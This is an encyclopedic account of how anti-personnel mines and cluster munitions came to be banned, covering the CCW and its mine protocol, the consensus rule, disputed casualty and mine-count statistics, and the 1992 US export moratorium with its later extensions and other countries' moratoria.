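# National landmine and cluster munition bans and the Ottawa and Oslo treaties

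## The weapons, and the law on them before 1992

Under the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, states give up anti-personnel mines entirely. These mines explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for bombs, shells and rockets that open and scatter smaller explosives over an area. In both cases some governments first renounced the weapon on their own, and coalitions of willing states then wrote a treaty outside the established disarmament forums, where any one state could have blocked it. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert 2021) lists 164 states as parties to the Mine Ban Treaty and 110 to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

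A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and states with some of the largest arsenals did not join the Ottawa and Oslo treaties. The main question is therefore whether the treaties restrain states that stay out. This question bears on proposals for a binding halt to the development of advanced AI, which a leading power could also decline to join. States that do join can later leave. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* (2025), by Tollefsen and Evans, two staff members of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that five members of the Mine Ban Treaty recently gave notice that they were leaving, citing national security.

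### How the weapons work

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off. *What is a mine?*, a guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes the common types. Blast mines lie under the soil and explode when someone steps on them. Directional fragmentation mines throw metal towards the enemy's likely approach when someone catches a tripwire or a soldier fires them by command. According to The Monitor, a research project of the campaign against the weapons, bounding mines spring about a metre into the air and explode. A blast mine wrecks the foot and leg, and infection then usually leads to amputation.

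After the First World War, armies began laying anti-personnel mines among their antitank mines, which enemy soldiers could otherwise easily lift by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* (1998), a background report for the US Congress. Minefields also slow attacking infantry and push it onto ground that the defenders' guns already cover. Other forces have aimed mines at civilians. The Viet Cong mined roads and trails partly to intimidate villagers, Soviet aircraft scattered small "butterfly" mines over Afghan provinces bordering Pakistan, and belts of mines around Angolan cities cut people off from farmland.

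Soldiers disagree about how useful mines are in battle. In US Army simulations and exercises cited by the Congressional Research Service, forces with advanced mines suffered fewer casualties and inflicted more, by a factor of two. The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a study of conflicts since 1940, concluded that mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities, and senior commanders from several countries endorsed that conclusion in 1996. Both findings can be true, since a weapon may save a platoon without changing the course of a war. Both also came from parties to the dispute, as the Army was resisting limits in Congress and the ICRC was campaigning for a ban.

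A landmine can stay active for decades after a war ends, and a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier. Cambodia exported food before 1970, but by the mid-1990s it was importing food, and mines had made much of its two most productive provinces unusable. A mine could cost as little as $3 to buy, and between $300 and $1,000 to clear.

Engineers had a partial answer to persistent mines, which have no mechanism that destroys or disables them after a set time. The scatterable mines that US forces fire from artillery or drop from aircraft do have one. Soldiers can set them to blow themselves up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that fails, the battery dies within 30 to 60 days and leaves the mine inert. The National Academies' *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) points out that such timers also let commanders control how long an obstacle lasts. A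 US Army officer told the Congressional Research Service that the two mechanisms together work more than 99.9% of the time. James Madison University lists one US artillery shell as carrying 36 of these mines, so at that rate 28 shells would leave about one live mine. If that rate holds in the field, these mines are a very large improvement on persistent ones. The timer does not protect a civilian who walks into the minefield before it runs out, however, and the ICRC rejects the idea that any anti-personnel mine is safe.

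Armies use cluster munitions against targets spread over a wide area, such as troops, vehicles or airfields, which a single warhead would mostly miss. The submunitions should explode when they land. Many do not, especially on soft ground, and they then endanger civilians much as mines do, writes the international lawyer Yves Sandoz in a United Nations note, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2010). The failure rate is the share that fails to explode and stays dangerous. At a failure rate of 5%, a rocket with 600 submunitions would leave 30 on the ground. Unlike a persistent mine, which is designed to stay active, an unexploded submunition has malfunctioned, so governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions could argue that better engineering would solve the problem.

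### The 1980 convention and its protocol on mines

In the 1970s the ICRC gathered experts to study weapons that seemed to need special limits, but the diplomatic conference that was then updating the laws of war adopted only general principles and named no weapons. The United Nations then took up the subject, and eighty-five states met in Geneva in 1979 and 1980. The working group on mines started from a British draft, according to *The Law of Land Mine Warfare*. The result was the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), or CCW, which contained the first treaty rules written for landmines and came into force in December 1983.

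The CCW itself contains almost no rules about weapons. Those rules are in separate protocols, originally three, and a state had to accept at least two of them to join. A government could therefore become a full member without accepting the protocol on mines.

The mine rules are in Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980). It defines a mine as a munition that the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle" detonates, so it treats antitank and anti-personnel mines alike. Submunitions that should explode on landing do not fit the definition, and no other part of the CCW dealt with them. On mines, the main provisions were these:

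- Armies may not aim mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately, and must take "feasible" precautions. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, military considerations included.
- In a town where no ground fighting is under way or imminent, they may lay mines by hand only close to an enemy military objective, or with some protection for civilians such as signs, sentries or fences.
- They may deliver mines from a distance only onto areas that contain military objectives, and only if they can accurately record the location or if each mine has a neutralising mechanism. A persistent mine dropped from an aircraft thus stayed lawful, provided that somebody could map where it fell.
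- They must record minefields planned in advance. For all others they must "endeavour" to.
- After the fighting, the parties must "endeavour to reach agreement" on clearance. Nobody has a duty to clear anything.

Protocol II left states free to make, stockpile and sell mines of every kind. Its rules mostly codified what careful armies already did. The Congressional Research Service observed that the provisions closely resembled existing US military doctrine, and a Senate committee found that the limits on remotely delivered mines did not affect American operations.

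Careless armies and guerrillas laid many of the mines, and the CCW's coverage of them was weak. It applied to wars between states and to wars of national liberation against colonial rule, foreign occupation or racist regimes, but not to ordinary civil wars. Sandoz attributes this gap to arguments from national sovereignty, which he finds unconvincing. The gap was serious because combatants have used mines mainly in internal conflicts, as Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch noted in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* (1996). States did not close it for mines until they amended Protocol II in 1996. Even in a war between states, a member had no obligations under the protocol toward an enemy that had neither joined nor agreed to apply it.

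There was also no procedure for dealing with violations, such as inspections, fact-finding or a body to hear complaints. The permissive rules made checking even harder. Sandoz explains that because some uses were legal, production and sale stayed legal too, and an outsider could seldom establish afterwards whether an army had used its mines lawfully.

Goose called the protocol completely ineffective, citing an estimate that armies and armed groups laid 65 million new mines in its first ten years. The figure is rough and comes from a campaigner. It is also weak evidence about the rules, because most of the mine-laying happened where Protocol II did not apply. The CCW had only 50 parties in the autumn of 1995, and the United States signed it in 1982 but the Senate did not approve it until 1995.

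### The consensus rule

Governments that wanted stricter law had two established forums in which to seek it, and both worked by consensus. In disarmament diplomacy, consensus means that no state formally objects, as the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. Consensus requires less than unanimity, since a state can dislike parts of a text and still let it through.

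Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". UNIDIR's *The Conference on Disarmament* (2023) explains that members also adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so one state can block a change to Rule 18 as well. The last treaty that the Conference negotiated was the nuclear test ban of 1996, and Australia had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote with India against. Ebo and Prizeman count more than 25 years since then without substantive negotiations.

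Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus only out of custom. Rosert found that delegates adopted the 1980 text without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and that later meetings treated this as a precedent. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that the precedent was not binding and that members could choose another procedure, but they kept consensus.

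Consensus lets a single objector weaken or block a text. Suppose forty states want to ban a weapon and one will accept nothing beyond a duty to mark minefields. Under majority voting, the forty get their ban and the objector stays out of it. Under consensus, they must choose between the marking duty and no agreement. If the objector is content with no agreement, it has little reason to move, and the others must weaken the text to what it will accept. Before the CCW's 1995 review conference in Vienna, delegates had been discussing a rule that no more than one self-destructing mine in 1,000 could fail; Goose reported that the figure emerging at the conference was one in 20. In 2001 a US-Danish proposal for a protocol on anti-vehicle mines failed for lack of consensus, with China prominent among the few doubters, the Arms Control Association reported. Other governments may share an objection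 but keep quiet while one delegation takes the blame, so nobody can be sure how many opponents a proposal has.

There is still a serious case for the consensus rule. Limits on weapons achieve little unless the armies that hold the weapons accept them, and a government that has joined a consensus should be readier to ratify the result. Sandoz accepts this reasoning but reports that often some states demanded and won major concessions in exchange for joining the consensus, then never ratified.

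CCW members do not have to accept new protocols, so a state that disliked a ban could have let the others adopt it and declined to join. Objectors instead blocked or weakened texts, which suggests that they expected a strong rule to harm their interests even if they never joined it.

### Steps outside the forums

A government that did not want to wait could act alone, through a moratorium or a national ban. An export moratorium suspends sales abroad but leaves the country's own army free to use the weapon. It ends on a set date or when the government lifts it. The American moratorium of 1992 initially ran for one year. A national ban is a permanent law, like the one Belgium passed in 1995, and can cover production and use as well as trade. It binds everyone under the state's jurisdiction, including its armed forces if the law says so, but a later parliament can repeal it without having to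 justify the decision to other governments.

A treaty binds each member towards all the others, and leaving takes time. Under the CCW, a state must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This delay matters most for weapons treaties, because a government is most likely to want a banned weapon back when it expects to fight. Any member can still leave unilaterally, and the treaty does not bind states that never joined.

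Pressure for all of these steps came largely from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, six non-governmental organisations formed the ICBL in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. The ICRC, a separate and much older body, is neutral between warring parties, protects and assists victims of war, and promotes humanitarian law. It rarely campaigns in public against a weapon, but in the mid-1990s it too publicly called for a total ban on anti-personnel mines.

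## Casualty figures and events that put the weapons on the agenda

When campaigners first called for a ban on anti-personnel mines, nobody knew how many people the mines killed and injured. Armies often kept no record of where they had laid them. The early evidence came mostly from hospitals, and many victims died before they reached anyone who kept patient records.

### Cambodia and the Red Cross surgeons

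In the spring of 1991, Physicians for Human Rights and Asia Watch, a division of Human Rights Watch, sent a team to Cambodia and the Thai border. One member, the surgeon and epidemiologist James Cobey, explains his method in *Our Work Isn't Finished Yet*, a Physicians for Human Rights interview. He picked out the mine injuries from about two years of surgical logbooks in government, charity and Red Cross hospitals, then scaled up the result using estimates of the number of hospitals and the population. He estimated that one in 236 Cambodians had stepped on a mine and reached a hospital.

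That figure left out everyone who died on the way to hospital, and Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia*, a review of events in 1991, put mine deaths in 1990 almost as high as injuries. However, the scaling-up depended on a guess at the number of hospitals. Physicians for Human Rights' *Where We Work* reports the finding as about 35,000 amputees. One in 236 of about eight million people is about 34,000, so the two numbers are probably the same estimate, with "injured" and "amputee" used loosely.

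The team's report, Human Rights Watch's *The Coward's War* (1991), also concluded that the CCW's 1980 protocol on mines had failed to protect civilians. The team delivered it to Cambodian leaders at the UN that September. According to Human Rights Watch, Prince Sihanouk then changed his speech of 26 September to call for a worldwide ban. Human Rights Watch is describing its own influence here, though its account is specific.

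Red Cross surgeons documented the injuries that mines cause. Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, reviewed a year of records from each of two ICRC hospitals, covering 757 patients. The 201 who had stepped on a buried mine averaged 4.6 operations each and together lost 210 feet or legs. The 369 hit by fragments averaged 2.5 operations each and lost 22 feet or legs. The 41 injured while handling a mine lost 39 hands or arms. Only six of the 757 died in hospital, which suggested that the most severely injured never reached one.

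A later medical paper, *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, calls this work an important basis of the campaign for a ban. The work was good evidence of how severe the wounds were, but it could not show how many people suffered them because the hospitals saw only a small proportion of the injured. It was also only limited evidence that most victims were civilians. Women, children under 16 and men over 50 made up 13% of the patients in one hospital and 30% in the other. This definition of civilians left out men of fighting age who were not combatants, and families may have been slower to bring wounded women in.

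### 26,000 casualties and 110 million mines

By 1995 politicians and newspapers were saying that landmines killed or injured 26,000 people each year and that 110 million mines were in the ground. Both figures relied heavily on the US State Department, whose *Hidden Killers* reports added up rough estimates for individual countries. The casualty figure is a weekly estimate multiplied by 52. Stork (1995), in *Hidden Death*, reports that the department's January 1995 update put casualties at about 500 a week.

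In July 1995 Senator Patrick Leahy, who was seeking a moratorium on American use of mines, entered a batch of press articles in the record of the US Senate. The articles, in the Congressional Record's *Support for Congressional Leadership Against Landmines* (1995), variously give 500 victims a week, 70 a day and one every 22 minutes. These look like several findings that agree, but they are roughly the same estimate in different units. (One every 22 minutes is closer to 24,000 a year.)

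Early estimates of the number of mines varied. One of Leahy's articles gave 80 to 110 million in 62 countries and another gave 85 to 100 million, while Leahy told the Senate that there were 100 million. A Reuters report that August, the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines*, gave only the top of the range, 110 million. Estimates for single countries were just as uncertain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cambodia's land mines* reported that some demining groups suggested 8 to 10 million mines in Cambodia, or about one per inhabitant, while the State Department suggested 4 to 7 million.

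Some of the sharpest criticism came from Chris Giannou, medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign to ban mines. In *Antipersonnel landmines*, Giannou (1997) listed "over 100 million mines" among the fictions about the subject. He wrote that nobody knew the number and that it hardly mattered, because a square kilometre of Angolan farmland is unusable whether it holds ten mines or ten million. He also rejected the usual statement about civilians, arguing that in most wars of the time soldiers were the majority of mine victims during the fighting, and civilians and deminers became the majority afterwards.

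The ICRC's register of mine incidents supports him on that point. It listed 9,384 casualties from more than 40 countries between January 1995 and November 1996, of whom 3,999, or 43%, were civilians. One of Leahy's articles had put the civilian share at 90%. The register recorded about 4,900 casualties a year, but Coupland, in *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, was certain that these were only a small minority of all victims. If the estimate of 26,000 a year was right, the register included about one in five. Coupland blamed the lack of data on armies and governments that withheld information, on the danger of fieldwork, and on donors who did not regard surveys as aid.

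Researchers who went into mined communities found heavy casualties. A study cited by Coupland found that mines had killed or injured one in 60 inhabitants of one district in Mozambique, well above earlier assumptions. In *Social cost of land mines in four countries*, Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes (1995) surveyed households in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique. About 6% of households reported a victim, and about a third of the victims had died in the blast, so hospital records would have missed them. Both studies chose countries with a serious mine problem, so neither gives a world total, but they make it plausible that the true figure is several times the recorded one.

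The estimate of mines in the ground has proved less reliable. Cambodian teams checked 898 suspected minefields and found no mines in 376 of them, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *Mines on the map, and money in the bank*. The empty fields covered about 1,000 square kilometres and the mined ones 353, so nearly three quarters of the suspected land was safe. In 1998 the State Department lowered its world estimate to 60 to 70 million mines. Surveyors have since largely switched from counting mines to measuring land, and they still find that far more land is suspected than is contaminated. In 2024 Somalia released 67 square kilometres of suspected land. Surveyors ruled out 63 of those without any clearance, and deminers found four anti-personnel mines in the part they cleared, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

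### Cluster munitions from Laos to Lebanon

Estimates for cluster munitions start from more reliable data, because armies often know how many they fired. The number left unexploded must still be calculated by multiplying the number of submunitions used by an assumed failure rate, so any error in the rate carries through to the result.

| Conflict | Submunitions used | Estimated unexploded | Failure rate implied |
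|---|---|---|---|
| Laos, 1964–1973 | about 270 million | about 80 million | 30% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 290,000 | 20,000–30,000 | 7–10% |
| Iraq, 2003 | nearly 2 million | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Southern Lebanon, 2006 | up to 4 million | up to 1 million | 25% |

The figures for Laos, which American aircraft bombed during the Vietnam War, are the ones the Lao authorities use. A national survey counted about 50,000 people killed or injured there by unexploded ordnance of all kinds between 1964 and 2008. UN mine action centres produced the estimates for Kosovo, where NATO dropped the bombs, and for Lebanon. For Iraq, Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) estimated the number of submunitions that American and British forces used, and concluded that cluster munitions had killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians in the invasion. The 5% for Iraq is only an illustration.

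Israel and the armed movement Hezbollah fought a 34-day war in Lebanon in July and August 2006. Both sides used cluster munitions, Hezbollah on a far smaller scale. On 30 August the UN's humanitarian chief, Jan Egeland, said that 90% of Israel's cluster strikes had come in the last 72 hours, when a ceasefire was clearly near, and called this "completely immoral". The UN then estimated that there were 100,000 unexploded submunitions, and within months its upper estimate was one million. Some of the duds were M85s, a type with a self-destruct mechanism that should have prevented the problem. Over the next year and a half, submunitions killed or injured about 200 civilians in southern Lebanon as they returned to their homes and fields.

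Handicap International published the first worldwide count of cluster munition casualties, *Fatal Footprint*, in November 2006. It confirmed 11,044 casualties in about two dozen countries and territories, 98% of them civilians. The group's fuller study, *Circle of Impact* (May 2007), raised the confirmed count to 13,306 and estimated the true total at 55,000 or more, perhaps 100,000. The confirmed counts are more reliable than these estimates, which rely on the same kind of extrapolation as the landmine figures. The 98% is probably somewhat too high, because armies seldom publish their own losses to unexploded submunitions.

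### Events and dates

On 15 January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield that deminers were clearing at Huambo in Angola, in front of press cameras. Most of the early national decisions against landmines came before her visit, although popular accounts often credit her with the ban. The American export moratorium dates from 1992. Leahy put the number of countries with such moratoria by July 1995 at 25 in one article and 18 in another. Belgium outlawed the weapon in 1995, and Canada called for a treaty in October 1996.

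Britain offers the best evidence that Diana affected government policy. In January 1997 its Conservative government opposed an immediate total ban, and a junior minister called her a "loose cannon". In May the new Labour government announced that Britain would give up anti-personnel mines. Labour had promised in its manifesto to ban their trade and manufacture, however, so the change of party explains the timing at least as well as Diana's influence does. She died on 31 August, the day before the final treaty negotiations opened in Oslo. Her death brought the talks far more press coverage, but nearly a hundred governments had already declared their support for a ban in June. She may have made it harder for some of them to withdraw that support.

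The case that the 2006 Lebanon war put cluster munitions on the agenda is stronger, though it too came after the first steps. Belgium's parliament voted to ban the weapons in February 2006, and Norway declared a moratorium in June, a month before the war. Most other national decisions came after the war, as did Norway's invitation to negotiate a treaty, in November 2006. Norway issued the invitation as a CCW review conference ended without agreeing to negotiate on cluster munitions, and that conference would have taken place without the war. The wars in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 had produced similar evidence without leading to a ban. After Kosovo, the ICRC pressed for new law, and in 2003 CCW members agreed on a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons, which left armies free to keep using cluster munitions.

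### How Landmine Monitor counts

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) created Landmine Monitor in 1998, and its researchers have since kept the main worldwide record of casualties. They count soldiers, deminers and civilians reported killed or injured by a device that a person or vehicle sets off. The record covers much more than the weapons the two treaties name. Of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, improvised mines 2,077, unexploded submunitions 58 and other abandoned or unexploded ordnance 1,431, according to the ICBL. Most of the rest involved antivehicle mines or unidentified devices. A separate report covers people hit during cluster munition attacks.

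The Monitor's researchers work from official records, questionnaires, media reports and conflict databases, and do not investigate in war zones. Many countries at war have no working system for recording casualties, so incidents in remote or contested areas go unrecorded. For Ukraine in 2024, the Monitor recorded 293 casualties and the UN's human rights office recorded a similar 283, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines regards both figures as too low because the same gaps in reporting affect both.

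ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) cites the latest Monitor's total of 6,929 casualties for 2025, the highest in five years. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which together are 44 short of the total. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602. Syria's number rose by more than half, largely because civilians were returning to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government, so a rise in casualties need not mean that anyone is laying more mines.

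The choice of sources can greatly change a country's casualty figure. In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* listed 745 casualties for Myanmar because its only source there was UNICEF; the final count was two and a half times as high. The preliminary data listed 296 casualties for Nigeria, while the government reported 577. A third of the incidents in the government's count were airstrikes and artillery fire, which the Monitor excludes.

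The recorded total of 6,929 casualties is not directly comparable with the 1990s figure of 26,000, so the difference does not establish that casualties fell by almost three quarters. The older figure was an estimate of all landmine victims, including those nobody recorded, while the newer one counts only recorded cases and includes victims of other ordnance. The ICRC's register held about 4,900 recorded casualties a year in 1995 and 1996, but the higher count now is not good evidence of a rise, because the Monitor's researchers search far more widely than the ICRC did.

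Casualty trends are more reliable when they come from a single country whose officials have counted in much the same way for decades. Cambodia recorded more than 4,300 casualties in 1996 and fewer than 100 a year recently. The Mine Ban Treaty may not account for all of this drop, because Cambodia's civil war ended in the late 1990s, just as the treaty came into force, and deminers have been clearing the land ever since.

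## The 1992 US landmine export moratorium and the moratoria that followed

In October 1992 the United States became the first country to stop exporting anti-personnel mines by law. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont, initiated the measure. In 1988, in a field hospital on the Honduras-Nicaragua border, he had met a boy who had lost a leg to a mine on a path near his home. Leahy described the meeting in a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995) and said it led him to start a fund for artificial limbs.

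Leahy's ally in the House of Representatives was Lane Evans, an Illinois Democrat and former Marine. In 1992 the Senate passed Leahy's amendment for a one-year halt to landmine exports, and Congress included it as section 1365 of the annual defence authorisation act, Public Law 102-484. President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 23 October.

### What the law stopped

The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* reprints section 1365 with its later amendments. While the moratorium lasted, the government could not sell anti-personnel mines abroad, finance their sale, transfer them, license their export or give them away as foreign aid. The definition covered mines fired by artillery or dropped from aircraft, booby traps, and hand-placed devices set off by remote control or a timer. Self-destructing mines were not exempt, and the president could not waive the ban. In November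 1992 the State Department suspended all such licences, sales and transfers "until further notice".

The law did not restrict American use or production of anti-personnel mines, but Congress declared a policy of seeking verifiable international agreements to prohibit their sale and export and to further limit their use, production and possession.

Exports were an easy place to start because the United States had little trade left to lose and its own forces would keep their mines. Congress noted that over ten years the State Department had approved ten commercial export licences, worth $980,000 in all. Over five years the Defense Department had approved the sale of 13,156 mines for $841,145. The stated purpose was to set an example for other countries in negotiations on an international agreement, and Leahy later said the amendment's one goal was to challenge them to join in. He also appealed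 to American self-interest, noting that cheap mines were spreading in the countries where American troops were likely to serve.

Human Rights Watch's *Export and Transfer of Landmines* reports that the United States exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. The figures, which the group obtained from the government under the Freedom of Information Act, exclude direct commercial sales. About 4.14 million of the mines were persistent, only about 80,000 could self-destruct, and the other 1.36 million were Claymores, directional mines that a soldier usually fires by command.

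That total averages roughly 230,000 mines a year. Leahy's follow-up bill, the U.S. Senate's *Landmine Moratorium Extension Act of 1993* (1993), put government sales over the previous ten years at 109,129 mines, or about 11,000 a year. The two figures are not exactly comparable because Human Rights Watch also counted mines supplied as military aid, but most of the exports probably took place before the 1980s.

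Mines exported earlier remained a problem long after the trade had stopped. Deminers have reported American-made mines in at least 29 affected countries and territories. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty declared 2.9 million American anti-personnel mines in their stockpiles, compared with 1.4 million from China and 1.06 million from Russia and the Soviet Union. A State Department official wrote in 2005 that nearly all the mines that deminers were clearing came from other countries. That may also be true, because the number of countries where American mines are found doesn't show what share of the cleared mines are American.

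Some small transfers continued. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States gave Canada 140 mines in 2001 for testing deminers' protective equipment, and Romania sent the US Navy 3,265 mines in 2003 and 2004. Section 1365 has no exception for training or research. Human Rights Watch asked the US government for years how it justified such transfers and got no answer.

### Extensions and expiry

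In July 1993, Leahy proposed a bill to extend the one-year moratorium by three years, because the United Nations conference to review the CCW and its protocol on mines was unlikely to meet before late 1994. The Senate leaders of both parties co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate approved an extension by 100 votes to 0. The extension became law on 30 November 1993, about five weeks after the original moratorium expired. The State Department's suspension, which had no end date, covered the gap.

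Congress went on to extend the moratorium five more times:

| Public Law | Date | Years added | Moratorium ran to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102-484 | 23 October 1992 | 1 (original term) | 1993 |
| 103-160 | 30 November 1993 | 3 | 1996 |
| 104-107 | 12 February 1996 | 1 | 1997 |
| 104-208 | 30 September 1996 | 3 | 2000 |
| 106-113 | 29 November 1999 | 3 | 2003 |
| 107-115 | 10 January 2002 | 5 | 2008 |
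| 110-161 | 26 December 2007 | 6 | 2014 |

The lengths of the two 1996 extensions can be inferred from a drafting mistake Congress made in 1999. It ordered the words "five-year" changed to "11-year", although the text by then read "eight-year". The editors of the U.S. Code made the change anyway and recorded the discrepancy.

Congress also exempted Claymores in 1996 through a definition in other legislation, according to an earlier Human Rights Watch report. The definition printed in section 1365 still covers hand-placed munitions that a soldier fires by remote control, which on its face includes Claymores. The exemption was modest by the standard of the later treaty, which also allows Claymores fired by a soldier and forbids only those set off by a tripwire.

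In January 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the United States would observe a permanent ban on landmine exports. Congress never made the ban permanent in law, so the legal prohibition still depended on extensions of the moratorium.

Congress does not seem to have extended the moratorium after 2007. The statute set a period of 22 years from 23 October 1992, which ended in October 2014. The same part of the Code includes laws passed as late as December 2023, yet its list of amendments to section 1365 stops in 2007. Landmine Monitor's *United States* (2013) also gives 2014 as the end of the moratorium. Landmine Monitor's *United States* (2022) still describes exports as prohibited by law, but the latest extension it cites is the one from 2007. The Code is the better evidence, and the moratorium in the statute almost certainly lapsed. Another provision of American law could in principle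 have kept the ban in force, but Landmine Monitor cites none.

Presidential policy, which a president can change without Congress, took the statute's place. On 23 September 2014, a month before the expiry, the White House announced in its *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden on Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2014) that outside the Korean Peninsula the United States would follow the main requirements of the Mine Ban Treaty, including its bans on using anti-personnel mines and on helping or encouraging anyone else to do what the treaty prohibits. In late 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, ending what the Quaker lobby group FCNL counts as a 32-year pause in exports. If section 1365 had still been in force, Congress would have had to change the law first.

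### The moratorium on use

Leahy and Evans wanted to restrict more than exports. In June 1994 Evans introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 4699* (1994), to stop the government from buying or producing anti-personnel mines for a year. The bill did not halt production, and in September 1995 Leahy was still telling the Senate that doing so would be a major step beyond American policy.

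In June 1995 Leahy introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 940* (1995), which would have barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines for one year, except in marked and guarded minefields along international borders. The moratorium would have begun three years after the bill became law, and the president could have extended it if other governments adopted similar moratoria. The 1992 law had relied on example to influence other governments, but this bill would also have pressured them by cutting off sales of American military equipment to any that exported anti-personnel mines, unless the president declared an emergency.

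On 4 August 1995 the Senate voted 67 to 27 to adopt Leahy's moratorium on landmine use, with wide exceptions. Forces could still lay mines along borders and in demilitarised zones, including the one between North and South Korea, and could still use antitank mines and munitions that a soldier fires by command. In February 1996 the measure became section 580 of Public Law 104-107, which also extended the export moratorium by a year. The use moratorium was due to start on 12 February 1999.

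Some soldiers supported Leahy. A column he placed in the Congressional Record quotes Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps: "We kill more Americans with our mines than we do anybody else." Gray argued that an army scattering mines from the air may have to advance through them a week later.

The serving Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, and in September 1997 they gave Congress a classified report on the moratorium's likely effects. According to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, they expected American casualties to rise by 15 to 35%, depending on the theatre of war, and saw the greatest danger in Korea and Southwest Asia. Outsiders could not check the estimate because it drew on secret war plans. The figure for Korea is also hard to assess because of the exemption for borders and demilitarised zones, although the exemption would not have covered mines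 scattered behind the border.

The administration asked Congress to repeal the moratorium, and Congress did so in section 1236 of the defence authorisation act for 1999. Clinton signed the act on 17 October 1998, less than four months before the moratorium would have begun, and noted that the act gave him the relief he had requested (Clinton, 1998, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The moratorium's three-year delay had given the Pentagon time to prepare and opponents time to get the law repealed.

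The votes of 1993 and 1995 suggest that a measure's prospects depended on how much it restricted the armed forces. No senator opposed the export moratorium, which took nothing away from them. The moratorium on use would have restricted them for a single year, with large exceptions, and their opposition ended it.

### Moratoria in other countries

The call for export moratoria soon moved to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted resolution 48/75 K on 16 December 1993. According to the summary of the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1993), the resolution called on states to agree to a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines that "pose grave dangers to civilian populations", and urged them to implement one. The wording allowed a government to argue either that every anti-personnel mine poses such a danger or that only the persistent ones do.

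General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but this one asked the Secretary-General to report on progress, which gave governments an occasion to put their positions on record. Italy, for example, submitted an announcement its foreign minister had made to the Assembly on 29 September 1994.

In Resolution 49/75 D of 15 December 1994, the UN General Assembly repeated its call for moratoria and added a much larger goal, the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines. President Clinton had proposed that goal to the Assembly in September, and the United States sponsored the resolution. One of the drafts in this series, the Assembly's *Moratorium on the export of anti-personnel land-mines*, had 57 sponsors, including Britain and the United States but not Russia, China, Israel or Pakistan.

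In May 1995 the European Union adopted a joint action, a common foreign policy decision that commits all its members. According to the ICRC's *Moratoria on exports of antipersonnel mines as of March 1996* (1996), it banned all exports of undetectable or persistent mines, and exports of any anti-personnel mines to states outside the CCW. The decision had no end date.

The table gives the main moratoria. "By" means that the halt was in place on that date but may have begun earlier.

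| State or group | Date | What it stopped exporting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1992 | All anti-personnel mines |
| France | By July 1993 | All |
| Belgium, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Poland | By June 1994 | Anti-personnel mines, with no exceptions named |
| Slovakia, South Africa | By June 1994 | All; South Africa made its halt permanent in late 1995 |
| Israel | July 1994 | All |
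| Russia | December 1994 | Persistent mines only, for three years |
| European Union | May 1995 | Undetectable and persistent mines; all mines to states outside the CCW |
| Czech Republic, South Korea | By March 1996 | All |
| Austria | By March 1996 | All, but only to states outside the CCW's mine protocol |
| United Kingdom | By March 1996 | Part of the trade |
| China | April 1996 | Mines that fall short of the CCW's revised mine rules |
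| Pakistan | By February 1999 | All |

A full halt ends a country's trade in landmines, while a halt on only undetectable or persistent mines may just change which mines it sells. Under the European Union's rule, a company could still export detectable, self-destructing mines to any member of the CCW, unless its own government was stricter, as the French and Belgian governments were. The CCW had 42 members in March 1995, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-1*, and China and Russia were among them.

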